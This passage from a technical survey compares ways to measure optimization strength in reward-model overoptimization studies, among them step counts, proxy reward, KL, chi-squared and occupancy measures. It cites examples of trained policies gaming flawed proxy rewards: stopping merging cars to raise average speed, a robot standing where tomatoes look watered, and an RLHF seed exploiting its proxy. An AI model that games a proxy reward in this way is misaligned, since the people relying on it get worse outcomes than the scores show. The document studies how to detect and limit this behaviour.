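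Counting training steps shows that the decline begins in the first pass through the data, which KL would hide. The cause therefore can't be repeated training on the same pairs, the usual explanation for overfitting. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* suggests instead that the regularization built into these losses approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the base policy. Once the policy has moved away, further training on the same dataset can raise the probability of responses that aren't in the dataset and so have no preference labels.

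Step counts are also useful because the other signals that are easy to compute predict win rate poorly. Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between win rate and either the training loss or how accurately the model ranked the pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that a higher loss on held-out pairs went with a better win rate, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse checkpoint. Its conclusion that early stopping is not an option, because developers cannot monitor the win rate during training, seems too strong. Rafailov and colleagues measured win rates at intermediate checkpoints with 256 prompts and a model as judge, and a developer could do this once and reuse the step count for later runs of the same recipe.

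*RePO* (2025) instead uses the average reward margin between winning and losing responses as the axis. Calculating this margin doesn't require a base policy, which avoids the computation needed for KL. The margin also reflects what training has achieved on the pairs, whereas a step count would rise even if the margin didn't change.

### Why n has no counterpart in training

For best-of-n, the sample count n measures the strength of selection. If no two responses have the same proxy score, the winner of n draws outscores, on average, a fraction n/(n + 1) of the base policy's responses. The winner of best-of-99 is therefore at the 99th percentile on average, whatever the base policy or proxy. On a log n axis, each doubling of n covers the same distance. For large n, log n differs from the usual KL formula by almost exactly 1.

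Best-of-n discards the n − 1 responses it doesn't select, whereas responses sampled in RL change the policy's weights and so affect later responses. Therefore, no value of n makes best-of-n equivalent to RL training on 10,000 responses.

Matching two methods on total compute does not match how hard they optimize, because total compute also depends on how many prompts the system will answer. A training run that generates 100,000 responses does as much sampling as best-of-100 on 1,000 prompts. For a million prompts, best-of-100 needs 100 million responses, while the trained policy needs only one per prompt beyond those generated in training. Each best-of-100 answer is still selected from 100 responses, however many prompts there are.

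### Capability as a measure of optimization

Model size can also serve as a measure of effort. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) defined optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They varied it by changing model size, training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game.

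As models grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and the fall was abrupt for four of those five. In one traffic task, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small models let cars merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Larger models stopped the merging cars, which raised the average speed but left some passengers stuck. A smooth curve fitted to the small models' results would not have predicted this change, so Pan and colleagues warn against relying on extrapolation.

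The experiments varied training steps only in the Atari game, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. True reward rose at first and then fell. This proxy appears to be one that caused no fall when model size varied, so whether a proxy looks safe can depend on which kind of optimization is increased. In the traffic task, more precise actions lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed about the same.

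These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected the KL at the peak. But their two policies differed in size by a factor of five and began as capable language models, while Pan and colleagues changed the parameter count by factors of 100 to 10,000 and trained agents on each task. Pan and colleagues' larger agents could find strategies that smaller ones could not, and counting steps or samples does not reflect that difference.

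### When to use a count

A step count is a good measure for deciding when to stop training if the recipe is fixed, with the same model, data, reward, batch sizes and learning-rate schedule. The stopping point still needs a safety margin, because small-batch runs in Li and colleagues' experiments that differed only in their random seed collapsed at between 31,000 and 46,000 responses. Compute is the right measure for comparing efficiency, for example when a developer wants to know which method gives the most gold reward for a given compute budget.

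These counts are misleading when used to compare resistance to overoptimization. Raychev and colleagues' comparison of two judges at matched training steps shows what each achieved for the same number of updates, but it does not establish that the two policies had moved equally far. The clearest sign of misuse is a peak that shifts when only the learning rate changes. If halving the rate moves the peak from step 200 to step 400 but leaves it at about the same KL, the slower run has taken twice as many steps to reach the same point and has not become more robust to the proxy's errors.

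## Using the proxy reward gained as the axis

Optimization can also be measured by the proxy reward gained, which is the optimized policy's average proxy reward minus the base policy's. This measures how much the optimization improved the reward it targeted, whereas step counts measure the work put in and KL measures how far the policy moved. It needs no gold labels, and developers usually log the proxy reward during training. It also stays the same when a change raises KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, such as when the policy stops using one of two equally good wordings.

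### Proxy reward against gold reward

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike than they had on a KL axis. PPO still started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

The similarity is a visual judgement, and the researchers give no figure for how far apart the peaks are. They also cut off the PPO curves at a proxy score of 1.6 to keep the plot readable, so it doesn't show whether the two methods decline in the same way beyond that score.

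Other results from the same experiments favour KL. The gold-reward curves of the PPO runs with and without a KL penalty coincide on a KL axis but separate on a proxy axis, because the penalized runs had more proxy reward at the same KL. The two policies of different sizes that peaked at nearly the same KL also had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, but the larger one gained less gold reward. If both gaps started near zero, the larger policy must have peaked at a smaller proxy gain, so the peaks would not line up as well on a proxy axis. Proxy reward is therefore the better axis for comparing PPO with best-of-n, but not for every comparison.

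### Why reweighting methods line up

Gao and colleagues don't explain why the curves move closer together, but we can derive a partial explanation. Take a single prompt, and let s be the proxy reward of a response. Let g(s) be the average gold reward of the base policy's responses that score s. Now suppose a method multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on s. Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so their average gold reward is still g(s). The method changes only how often each score occurs:

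gold reward = average of g(s) over the optimized policy's scores

Exponential tilting meets this condition because its factor is exp(s/λ), apart from rescaling. Best-of-n also meets it if it breaks ties at random, because a response's chance of being selected then depends only on how its score ranks.

If g is a straight line, the average of g(s) depends only on the average of s. Any two such methods with the same mean proxy reward then have the same gold reward, and their curves coincide exactly. If g bends gently, the spread of the scores also matters:

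gold reward ≈ g(m) + ½ × g″(m) × V

Here m and V are the mean and variance of the optimized policy's scores, and g″ is the curvature of g, which is negative where g bends downwards. Two methods with the same m differ by about half the curvature times the difference in their variances.

For example, suppose the base policy's scores follow a standard normal distribution and g(s) is s − 0.2s² plus a constant. Both tilting and best-of-n shift the distribution upwards, but only best-of-n narrows it. The table compares best-of-100 with the tilted policy that has the same mean score.

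| | Tilting | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Variance of scores | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gain in gold reward | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| KL (nats) | 3.1 | 3.6 |

Best-of-n does slightly better because fewer of its responses fall far out on the curve, where gold reward drops. The peaks are still close together, at a proxy gain of 2.50 for tilting and about 2.55 for best-of-n. On a KL axis they are further apart, at 3.1 and 3.7 nats.

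This argument covers one prompt at a time, and averaging over prompts adds another difference between the methods. Suppose the proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 2 on another, and both methods gain 3 points on average. Best-of-n's gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so it gains 2 points on the first prompt and 4 on the second. Tilting with a single λ gains in proportion to the variance, so it gains 1.2 and 4.8 points. Even with equal average proxy gains, tilting may therefore be past the peak on the second prompt while best-of-n is not.

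Trained policies need not meet the condition. Changing a network's weights can favour some responses, such as longer ones, over others with the same proxy score, so a trained policy has its own version of g. If PPO leaves the scores as widely spread as tilting does, the spread could explain its larger early gap. The spread does not easily explain PPO's higher peak, because a wider spread lowers gold reward where g bends downwards. PPO therefore probably also changed which responses the policy gave at each score.

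Both of Aouad and colleagues' methods reweight the same responses, so their data would allow a clean test of the derivation, but they published reward curves only for best-of-n.

### Why random error alone gives no peak

Gao and colleagues work out g for a simple kind of imperfect proxy, which equals the gold reward X plus an independent error Z. If both are normally distributed, the average gold reward at proxy score s is

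g(s) = mean of X + (s − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

If the gold reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, the slope is 1/1.5, or two thirds. So a policy that gains 3 points of proxy reward gains 2 points of gold reward, and the remaining point comes from selecting responses whose errors raise the proxy reward. Because g is a straight line, best-of-n and tilting follow the same curve of gold against proxy reward.

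More error makes the line flatter, but its slope stays positive as long as the gold reward varies, so this model cannot produce a peak.

With independent normal error, changing the distribution of the gold reward can't make g fall either. The slope of g at any score equals the variance of the gold reward among responses with that score, divided by Var(Z), so it is never negative. Real gold rewards aren't quite normal. Aouad and colleagues examined four prompts and found that the gold scores were skewed towards low values on all of them. Under this kind of error, such skew can flatten g at high scores but cannot make it fall.

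Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed fall that either the error breaks these assumptions or something else is also going wrong. A different kind of error can cause a peak in gold reward. Suppose the gold reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy matches it for 999 responses in 1,000 but adds 5 points to the remaining one regardless of its quality. A proxy score of 3 then nearly always belongs to a good response, so g(3) is 2.9. A score of 5 nearly always belongs to an average response that received the bonus, so g(5) is close to zero. Under best-of-n, gold reward peaks at about 2.3 near n = 150 and falls to about 1 by n = 3,000.

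Under exponential tilting, the gold reward in this example never falls. The factor exp((X + Z)/λ) splits into one factor for X and one for Z, so tilting always selects for gold reward as well as error. At a proxy gain of 2.75, best-of-100 has a gold reward of about 2.3, while the tilted policy has 1.2. So even methods that only reweight by score can have very different gold rewards at the same proxy gain when g bends sharply.

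### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw scores from different reward models have no common zero or unit. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only from differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not affect its training. Developers therefore need to recentre the scores by subtracting the base policy's average score. Aouad and colleagues did this separately for each prompt, which also removes differences between easy and hard prompts.

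The unit also needs fixing, and there are two common ways to do it. One, used by Aouad and colleagues, is to divide each proxy's scores by their standard deviation over the full set of evaluation responses. This is easy and needs no labels, but the resulting axis is close to KL. If the base policy's scores are normal, a tilted policy that gains z standard deviations has a KL of exactly z²/2 nats. The rescaled proxy gain is then √(2 × KL), so for tilting it carries the same information as KL.

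Gao and colleagues instead recalibrated their proxies. The difference between two proxy scores implies a probability that the first response is better, and they multiplied all the scores by the constant that made these probabilities best fit the gold model's. They needed this step because the training labels recorded only which response had scored higher, not by how much. For example, a difference of 4 points implies a 98% preference. If the gold model's preference for such pairs is about 73%, the difference should be 1 point, so all the scores should be divided by 4. A developer without a gold model could fit the constant to held-out human comparisons.

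Both adjustments preserve the order of responses, so they never change what best-of-n selects. Gao and colleagues applied theirs after the experiments and expected little effect on PPO, because its optimizer is insensitive to the scale of the loss. That reasoning fits their runs without a KL penalty, but with a penalty, doubling the proxy reward before training has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient λ.

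Developers should then score the base and optimized policies on the same held-out prompts, with fresh responses, because on training prompts part of the gain may come from the policy learning those particular prompts. For best-of-n, one large set of responses per prompt is enough to compute the whole curve. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. averaged over every possible subset of n responses instead of drawing new samples for each n. In a set of N responses, the one ranked k-th from the bottom by proxy score has the highest proxy score in a fraction C(k − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's proxy and gold scores by that fraction and summing them gives the average best-of-n scores, with much less noise than drawing new samples.

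### Proxy points

A developer could also use proxy reward to decide when to stop training. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) defines a proxy point as the value of a proxy reward beyond which further increases lower true performance. The researchers used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. METEOR measures how closely the line matches the wording and phrasing of the human reply. The intent reward is 1 if the line has the same purpose as that reply, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

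They first trained PPO on each of the two rewards separately, with no KL penalty, and both times the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different point from the two proxy points found separately, and using that peak as the target gave better results. The best value at which to stop increasing one proxy reward can therefore depend on the value of the other, which a plot against a single proxy reward would not show.

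Their best method kept the policy as close as possible to the base policy while holding METEOR at 0.23 and the intent reward at 0.48. It outperformed ordinary PPO and remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. With targets 10% lower, the score rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value. Targets 10% higher also gave worse results.

This is good evidence that a proxy value can work as a stopping point within one setup, but it doesn't locate that point precisely. The METEOR scores in the single-reward plot ran only from about 0.18 to 0.23, so a 10% change in the target covers nearly half of that range. The evaluation score was an average of other text measures, half of them for diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it because it would fall when either reward was pushed too far, so the peak is partly a result of that choice. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization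 in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) finds the proxy point in the same way for a language-model reward, using a gold model as the ground truth.

### Different, bounded and missing proxies

The proxy reward at which gold reward peaks for one reward model is a poor guide to where it peaks for another, even after rescaling. Suppose two proxies both equal the gold reward, with variance 1, plus independent normal error, with variance 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. A gain of two standard deviations brings 1.63 points of gold reward on the first proxy but only 1.15 on the second. Recalibration roughly corrects this by shrinking the noisier proxy's scores more. But it relies on ordinary responses, so it cannot correct errors that appear only at high scores, where the peak lies.

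*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for policies that exactly optimize a KL-penalized reward. It compares a policy optimized for the proxy with one optimized for the gold reward, and shows that the loss depends on the residual, the part of the preferences that the proxy gets wrong. Measuring that residual requires more than the proxy's scores.

Bounded scores cause a different problem. If a proxy's maximum score is 10 and nearly every response already scores 10, the average stops rising even if training continues to change the policy, so it fails the test that an axis should rise with optimization. If the score is a probability, plotting its log-odds instead spreads out the values near 1.

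A pass/fail proxy is the extreme case. Because g has just two values, the gold reward of any reweighting method for a given prompt is linear in the pass rate and cannot peak between the endpoints. Moskovitz and colleagues' intent reward is pass/fail, yet their evaluation score peaked. PPO probably changed the wording and variety of its lines within each intent, and differences between prompts may also have contributed to the peak.

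Proxy reward has an advantage over KL when scores are heavy-tailed, because it would reflect the large gains that Kwa and colleagues' construction achieves with almost no KL. But the mean score would then depend on a handful of responses with enormous scores, and another policy could reach the same mean by improving every response a little. Reporting the median alongside the mean would distinguish the two policies.

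Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model whose score could serve as the axis. The reward that DPO implies is λ times a response's log probability ratio, so its average over the policy's own responses is λ times the KL. A developer could score the policy with a separately trained reward model, but the policy was not optimized against that model's particular errors.

### Comparing methods at matched reward

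If proxy reward is a fair common scale, researchers can compare methods by choosing a proxy gain that all of them reach and checking what else changed by that point. They then need gold labels or human ratings for only one version of each policy.

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to diffusion models, which generate images or scenes by gradually removing noise. In one task, the model arranged furniture in a 3D bedroom and was rewarded for placing a TV stand in front of the bed. The paper compares three RL methods at the same average reward by measuring how often objects collided, which the reward did not cover. The collision rate was 54% before training. It rose to 63% and 64% under two earlier methods and to 59% under the paper's own method. The new method therefore raised the collision rate least for the same reward, though this was a single layout task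 and the results were reported without error margins.

In their main image results, they report each method at the checkpoint where it best balances reward and diversity, rather than using this design. The new method also has the highest reward at these checkpoints. In another comparison, they hold diversity constant.

Matching rewards shows which method has fewer side effects at one level of proxy reward. It does not show where each method peaks, and the ranking could reverse at a higher reward. Neupane and colleagues also had no gold reward model, and a low collision rate is only one part of what makes a room good. Policies with the same proxy reward can also differ, since a method that exploited the proxy's errors could reach the same score with much worse responses.

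## Chi-squared and other f-divergences

KL depends on the log of each response's probability ratio (its optimized probability divided by its base probability), so it can stay small even when a rare response becomes thousands of times more likely. Other divergences use the same ratios but give large ones either more weight or less.

### How each divergence weights a ratio

An f-divergence is any measure of the form

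D = average of f(ratio) over the base policy's responses

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio always averages 1 over the base policy's responses, so convexity guarantees that D is never negative. KL uses f(t) = t log t, chi-squared (χ²) uses (t − 1)², and total variation uses ½|t − 1|. Chi-squared is therefore the variance of the ratio. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some responses to others, so it cannot exceed 1. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, where optimization raises the better one to 0.75, chi-squared and total variation are both 0.25, while KL is 0.131 nats.

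Rényi divergences take the log of a similar average. The Rényi divergence of order α is

log [average of ratio^α over the base policy's responses] ÷ (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). As α goes to infinity, it approaches the log of the largest ratio between the probability the optimized policy assigns to an output and the probability the reference policy assigns to it.

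Averaging over the optimized policy's responses instead makes the weights easier to compare. KL is then the average of log t, and chi-squared is the average of t − 1. Total variation is the average of 1 − 1/t, where responses that became less likely count as zero.

| The response became | KL: log t | Chi-squared: t − 1 | Total variation: 1 − 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times likelier | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |
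| 10 times likelier | 2.30 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 times likelier | 6.91 | 999 | 0.999 |

Under KL, a response that became 1,000 times likelier counts ten times as much as one that became twice as likely. Under chi-squared it counts 999 times as much, and under total variation only twice as much.

The earlier policy, which raises one response from once in a million tries to once in a hundred, has a KL of 0.08 nats, less than the formula gives for best-of-2. Its chi-squared is about 100, the same as for best-of-200, and its total variation is only 0.01. Chi-squared would therefore give a developer worried about rare, dangerous responses a much clearer warning. The warning would be just as strong if the response were harmless, because the probability ratio doesn't measure quality.

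Like KL, chi-squared counts changes that affect neither reward. If training in the two-answer example also eliminates one of two equally good wordings of each answer, chi-squared rises from 0.25 to 1.5 and total variation from 0.25 to 0.5. No f-divergence can fall when we count wordings separately instead of as one response. If PPO's extra KL comes from changes that affect neither reward, choosing a different f will not remove the excess.

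### Best-of-n on each scale

For best-of-n, all these divergences have formulas that depend only on n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived them from the ranks of the responses. Let u be the fraction of the base policy's responses that a given response outscores. The winner of n draws falls below rank u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. A response at rank u therefore becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging f of that ratio over all ranks from 0 to 1 gives

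chi-squared = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

total variation = (1 − 1/n) × n^(−1/(n−1))

Rényi divergence of order 2 = log [n²/(2n − 1)]

| n | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 7.26 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 31.3 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.22 | 499 | 0.99 |

These values are exact if proxy scores vary continuously and no two responses have the same score. Mroueh states the equality only for KL, but it also follows for the other divergences from the argument from ranks. With ties or repeated responses, the formulas are upper bounds, and the chi-squared bound is the loosest. If the best response has a base probability of 1%, optimization can raise that probability at most 100-fold, so chi-squared levels off at 99, while the formula gives 4,999 at n = 10,000. For KL, the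 corresponding figures are 4.6 and 8.2 nats.

Under best-of-n sampling, chi-squared grows roughly as n/2, so it behaves much like a count of draws. Total variation is a poor axis for studying overoptimization because it approaches its maximum so early. The illustrative best-of-n curve peaks at n = 147, where total variation is already 0.96, so the whole decline back to the base policy's level fits into the last 4% of the scale.

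For best-of-n alone, changing the divergence only changes the horizontal spacing of points on the curve. To test whether chi-squared puts the peaks of different methods at the same position, we return to the example with normal proxy scores, where the average gold reward at score s is s − 0.2s² plus a constant. The table gives the position of each method's peak.

| Axis | Tilting | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
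| Gain in proxy reward | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| KL | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Total variation | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Chi-squared | 517 | 55 |

On a chi-squared axis, the peaks are a factor of nine apart and their order is reversed. Best-of-n peaks at about n = 112, where it cannot make any response more than 112 times as likely. Exponential tilting has no such cap when the scores are normal, so a few very high-scoring responses become far more likely and dominate the average. A chi-squared limit of 55, learned from best-of-n, would stop tilting at a proxy gain of 2.0 instead of 2.5. In this example, that reduces the gold gain only from 1.25 to 1.20, because the curve is flat near its peak.

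A Rényi order of about 1.2 makes these two peaks coincide at 3.8. But if the gold curve bent half as sharply, the order would have to be about 1.1, so a developer could not reuse the same order for a new proxy. For best-of-n alone, the order hardly matters, since at large n every Rényi divergence is log n minus a constant.

### Which assumption about reward suits which divergence

Each divergence limits how far the average reward can move, given an assumption about how reward is distributed under the base policy.

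| Assumption about reward | Largest change in average reward |
|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | σ√(2 × KL) |
| Finite standard deviation σ | σ√χ² |
| Bounded | (maximum − minimum) × total variation |

A sub-Gaussian reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling on gold reward is the first row's bound for a normally distributed reward. Mroueh proves the bound for every sub-Gaussian reward and every policy, and points out that a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, he adds a term proportional to KL, so the ceiling rises faster than the square root of KL.

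The chi-squared limit has a short proof. Write w for the probability ratio of a response, r for its reward and μ for the base policy's average reward. The optimized policy's average reward is the base policy's average of w × r. Since w averages 1,

change in average reward = average of (w − 1)(r − μ) over the base policy's responses

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is chi-squared and the average of (r − μ)² is σ², so the change is at most σ√χ². Restricting chi-squared therefore rules out Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed construction when the variance is finite.

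The same line of algebra gives an exact result as well as a limit:

change in average reward = ρ × σ × √χ²

where ρ is the correlation, over the base policy's responses, between the probability ratio and the reward. With gold reward in place of r, this describes overoptimization precisely. As optimization continues, √χ² keeps growing, and gold reward falls once ρ shrinks faster than √χ² grows. Without gold labels a developer can estimate χ² but not ρ, so chi-squared cannot locate the peak on its own.

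For normally distributed rewards, the KL limit is usually much closer to the actual gain. With σ = 1, best-of-64 raises the average reward by 2.34, while the KL limit is 2.52 and the chi-squared limit is 5.59. At n = 2, the actual gain is 0.56, and the chi-squared limit of 0.58 is slightly closer than the KL limit of 0.62. Some unusual reward distributions reach the chi-squared limit at n = 64. In these, most responses have nearly the same reward and the top few per cent are far better. Chi-squared is the natural unit for a developer who cannot rule out such a distribution and will assume only that the variance is finite.

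Total variation suits pass/fail rewards. If the base policy passes a test 37% of the time, best-of-4 passes 84% of the time, because it fails only when all four draws fail. The increase of 0.47 equals the total variation in the table, so no tighter limit on the increase is possible without more information about the reward.

Mroueh also applies total variation to the proxy's errors. If the proxy is always within ε of the gold reward, the gain in gold reward can fall short of the gain in proxy reward by at most 2ε × total variation. At n = 64 this bound has reached 92% of its maximum, so it is almost no help in predicting where gold reward starts to decline.

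To explain the decline itself, he separately assumes that the proxy overestimates gold reward by an amount at least proportional to a KL divergence. Subtracting that amount from the σ√(2 × KL) ceiling gives an expression much like Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with a square-root rise and a linear fall. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the KL in the subtracted term belongs to a policy tilted towards the gold reward, not the one being measured, and the fall comes from the assumption rather than from the tails of the reward.

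Another argument for chi-squared comes from how developers train reward models. Training reduces the average error on a dataset, which often consists of responses from the base policy or something close to it. Suppose the root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses is ε. By the same inequality, the average absolute error on the optimized policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + χ²). If ε is 0.5, this bound is about 2.8 for best-of-64.

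The quantity 1 + χ² is called a coverage coefficient because it indicates how well data from the base policy represent the optimized policy. A set of m base-policy responses, reweighted to represent the optimized policy, is worth roughly m/(1 + χ²) responses sampled directly from that policy. For best-of-1,000, about 500 reweighted responses are worth one direct sample. Chi-squared is therefore a natural measure of how far optimization has pushed the proxy beyond the data that support it, although this argument gives only the worst case, and the errors may grow much more slowly.

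### A guarantee for correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this reasoning into a guarantee about true reward. It first defines a reasonable proxy as one that is r-correlated, meaning that its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the situations and actions that the base policy encounters. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations the base policy never encounters. A learned reward model meets the definition if its error is small on the base policy's behaviour. For example, if its mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

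They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This is a stricter criterion than the one for overoptimization. In the illustrative best-of-n curve, the decline from the peak to the base policy's level counts as overoptimization but not reward hacking.

Their main theorem measures both gains in standard deviations under the base policy:

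true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The proof writes the standardized proxy as r times the standardized true reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from true reward. If the correlation is perfect, this limit is zero and the true gain equals the proxy gain.

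To see what the theorem provides in practice, suppose that r = 0.8 and the proxy scores are normal, and apply it to best-of-n:

| n | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 |
| 22 | 1.91 | 10.3 | None |

The guarantee peaks at around n = 5 and disappears by n = 22. A developer could calculate where the peak falls after having people rate a sample of the base policy's responses, without rating any from the optimized policy. But stopping at the peak is extremely cautious, because the theorem must hold for even the worst proxy with the same correlation. If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal, the true gain would already be 0.93 at n = 5 and would keep rising indefinitely. The guarantee may therefore peak far from where the true reward does.

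Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any correlation below 1, there are cases where a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain cannot exceed zero. Maximizing the guaranteed gain therefore protects against doing worse than the base policy but does not ensure any improvement. The theorem also requires the optimized policy to do only what the base policy could do, since chi-squared is otherwise infinite.

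### Action distributions and occupancy measures

So far each policy has produced one response to one prompt. When an agent takes many actions in a row, its early actions affect the situations it meets later, so there are two ways to compare policies. One is to compare action distributions by measuring how differently the two policies would act in each situation the optimized policy reaches, then averaging. The other is to compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions it goes through over time, usually with later steps discounted.

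An agent might work for 100 steps, with a small chance at each step of entering a bad state that it cannot leave. If this chance is 0.1% under the base policy and 1% under the optimized policy, the KL between their action distributions is only 0.014 nats per step while the agent is safe, and zero afterwards. Yet the chance of ending in the bad state rises from 10% to 63%. Averaging the KL over steps makes this increase hard to see, but comparing how much time the agents spend in each state would show it clearly. Summing the KL over the whole run also helps, since the total is about 0.9 nats.

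Laidlaw and colleagues found such a case in a simulator of blood-glucose control. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy because the proxy reward emphasized the cost of insulin. Its actions looked similar, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They also proved that no penalty on an f-divergence between action distributions, however it is scaled, can guarantee that true reward improves in every problem. Their guarantee for correlated proxies therefore uses the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures.

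In ordinary RLHF, where a model gives one response to each prompt, the two approaches are identical. They differ when developers train language-model agents over several turns of conversation or with tools, so the choice between them will matter for an overoptimization plot in those settings.

Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so researchers have to estimate their ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to classify which of the two policies a given situation and action came from. If the network is trained perfectly, its log-odds equal the log of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. In the glucose simulator, they compared the network's output with the exact log ratio and found a good match. A developer could use the same method to place agents on an occupancy axis, but their positions would depend partly on how well the discriminator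 was trained.

### Results with chi-squared as a penalty

The experiments used four simulated environments and one RLHF task. Three environments, for traffic, pandemic policy and glucose control, came from Pan and colleagues. The fourth was a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and can earn proxy reward by standing where all of them appear watered. In the RLHF task, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy 70 million and the gold model 8 billion. The table gives the median and standard deviation of true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

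| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
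| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | – | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

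Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below the base policy. The largest improvement from a better penalty was in glucose control, where true reward rose from −73.4 thousand with action KL to −47.6 thousand with occupancy chi-squared. Most of that improvement came from using occupancy measures, since occupancy KL reached −48.9 thousand and switching to chi-squared added only about 5% of the total gain. Chi-squared made a much larger difference in the gridworld, but occupancy KL gave the best result in the pandemic task.

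Chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 in the RLHF result is small, at half the standard deviation of the KL runs. But chi-squared was clearly more reliable. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the policies trained with chi-squared beat the base policy in 52% to 54% of comparisons. Those trained with KL beat it in 12% to 54%, because the policy from one of the five seeds exploited the proxy. Chi-squared was also easier to tune. Its median reward stayed above the base policy's over a hundredfold range of penalty strengths, compared with about a threefold range for KL.

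These results show that chi-squared can be a better penalty, but not that it is a better axis for measuring optimization. A penalty affects which policies training produces, while an axis has to place policies sensibly however they were produced. Chi-squared could steer training away from rare responses very effectively even if gold reward peaked at a chi-squared of 50 for one method and 500 for another, as in the example with normal scores. Laidlaw and colleagues compare finished policies at the best penalty strength, which they chose using the true reward. They do not plot true reward against chi-squared or compare best-of-n with RL. A direct test would plot true reward against both KL and chi-squared for the policies trained with each penalty, and check which axis brings the curves closer together.

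*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also proposes replacing KL with chi-squared in RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical and its algorithm as similar to DPO. In methods like DPO, a chi-squared penalty generally makes the reward implied by a policy proportional to the probability ratio instead of its log. DPO can increase its margin without limit by making the rejected response less likely, since the log ratio has no lower bound. The ratio cannot fall below zero, so under chi-squared this soon stops increasing the margin, and any further increase must come from making the preferred response more likely, which incurs a quickly growing penalty.

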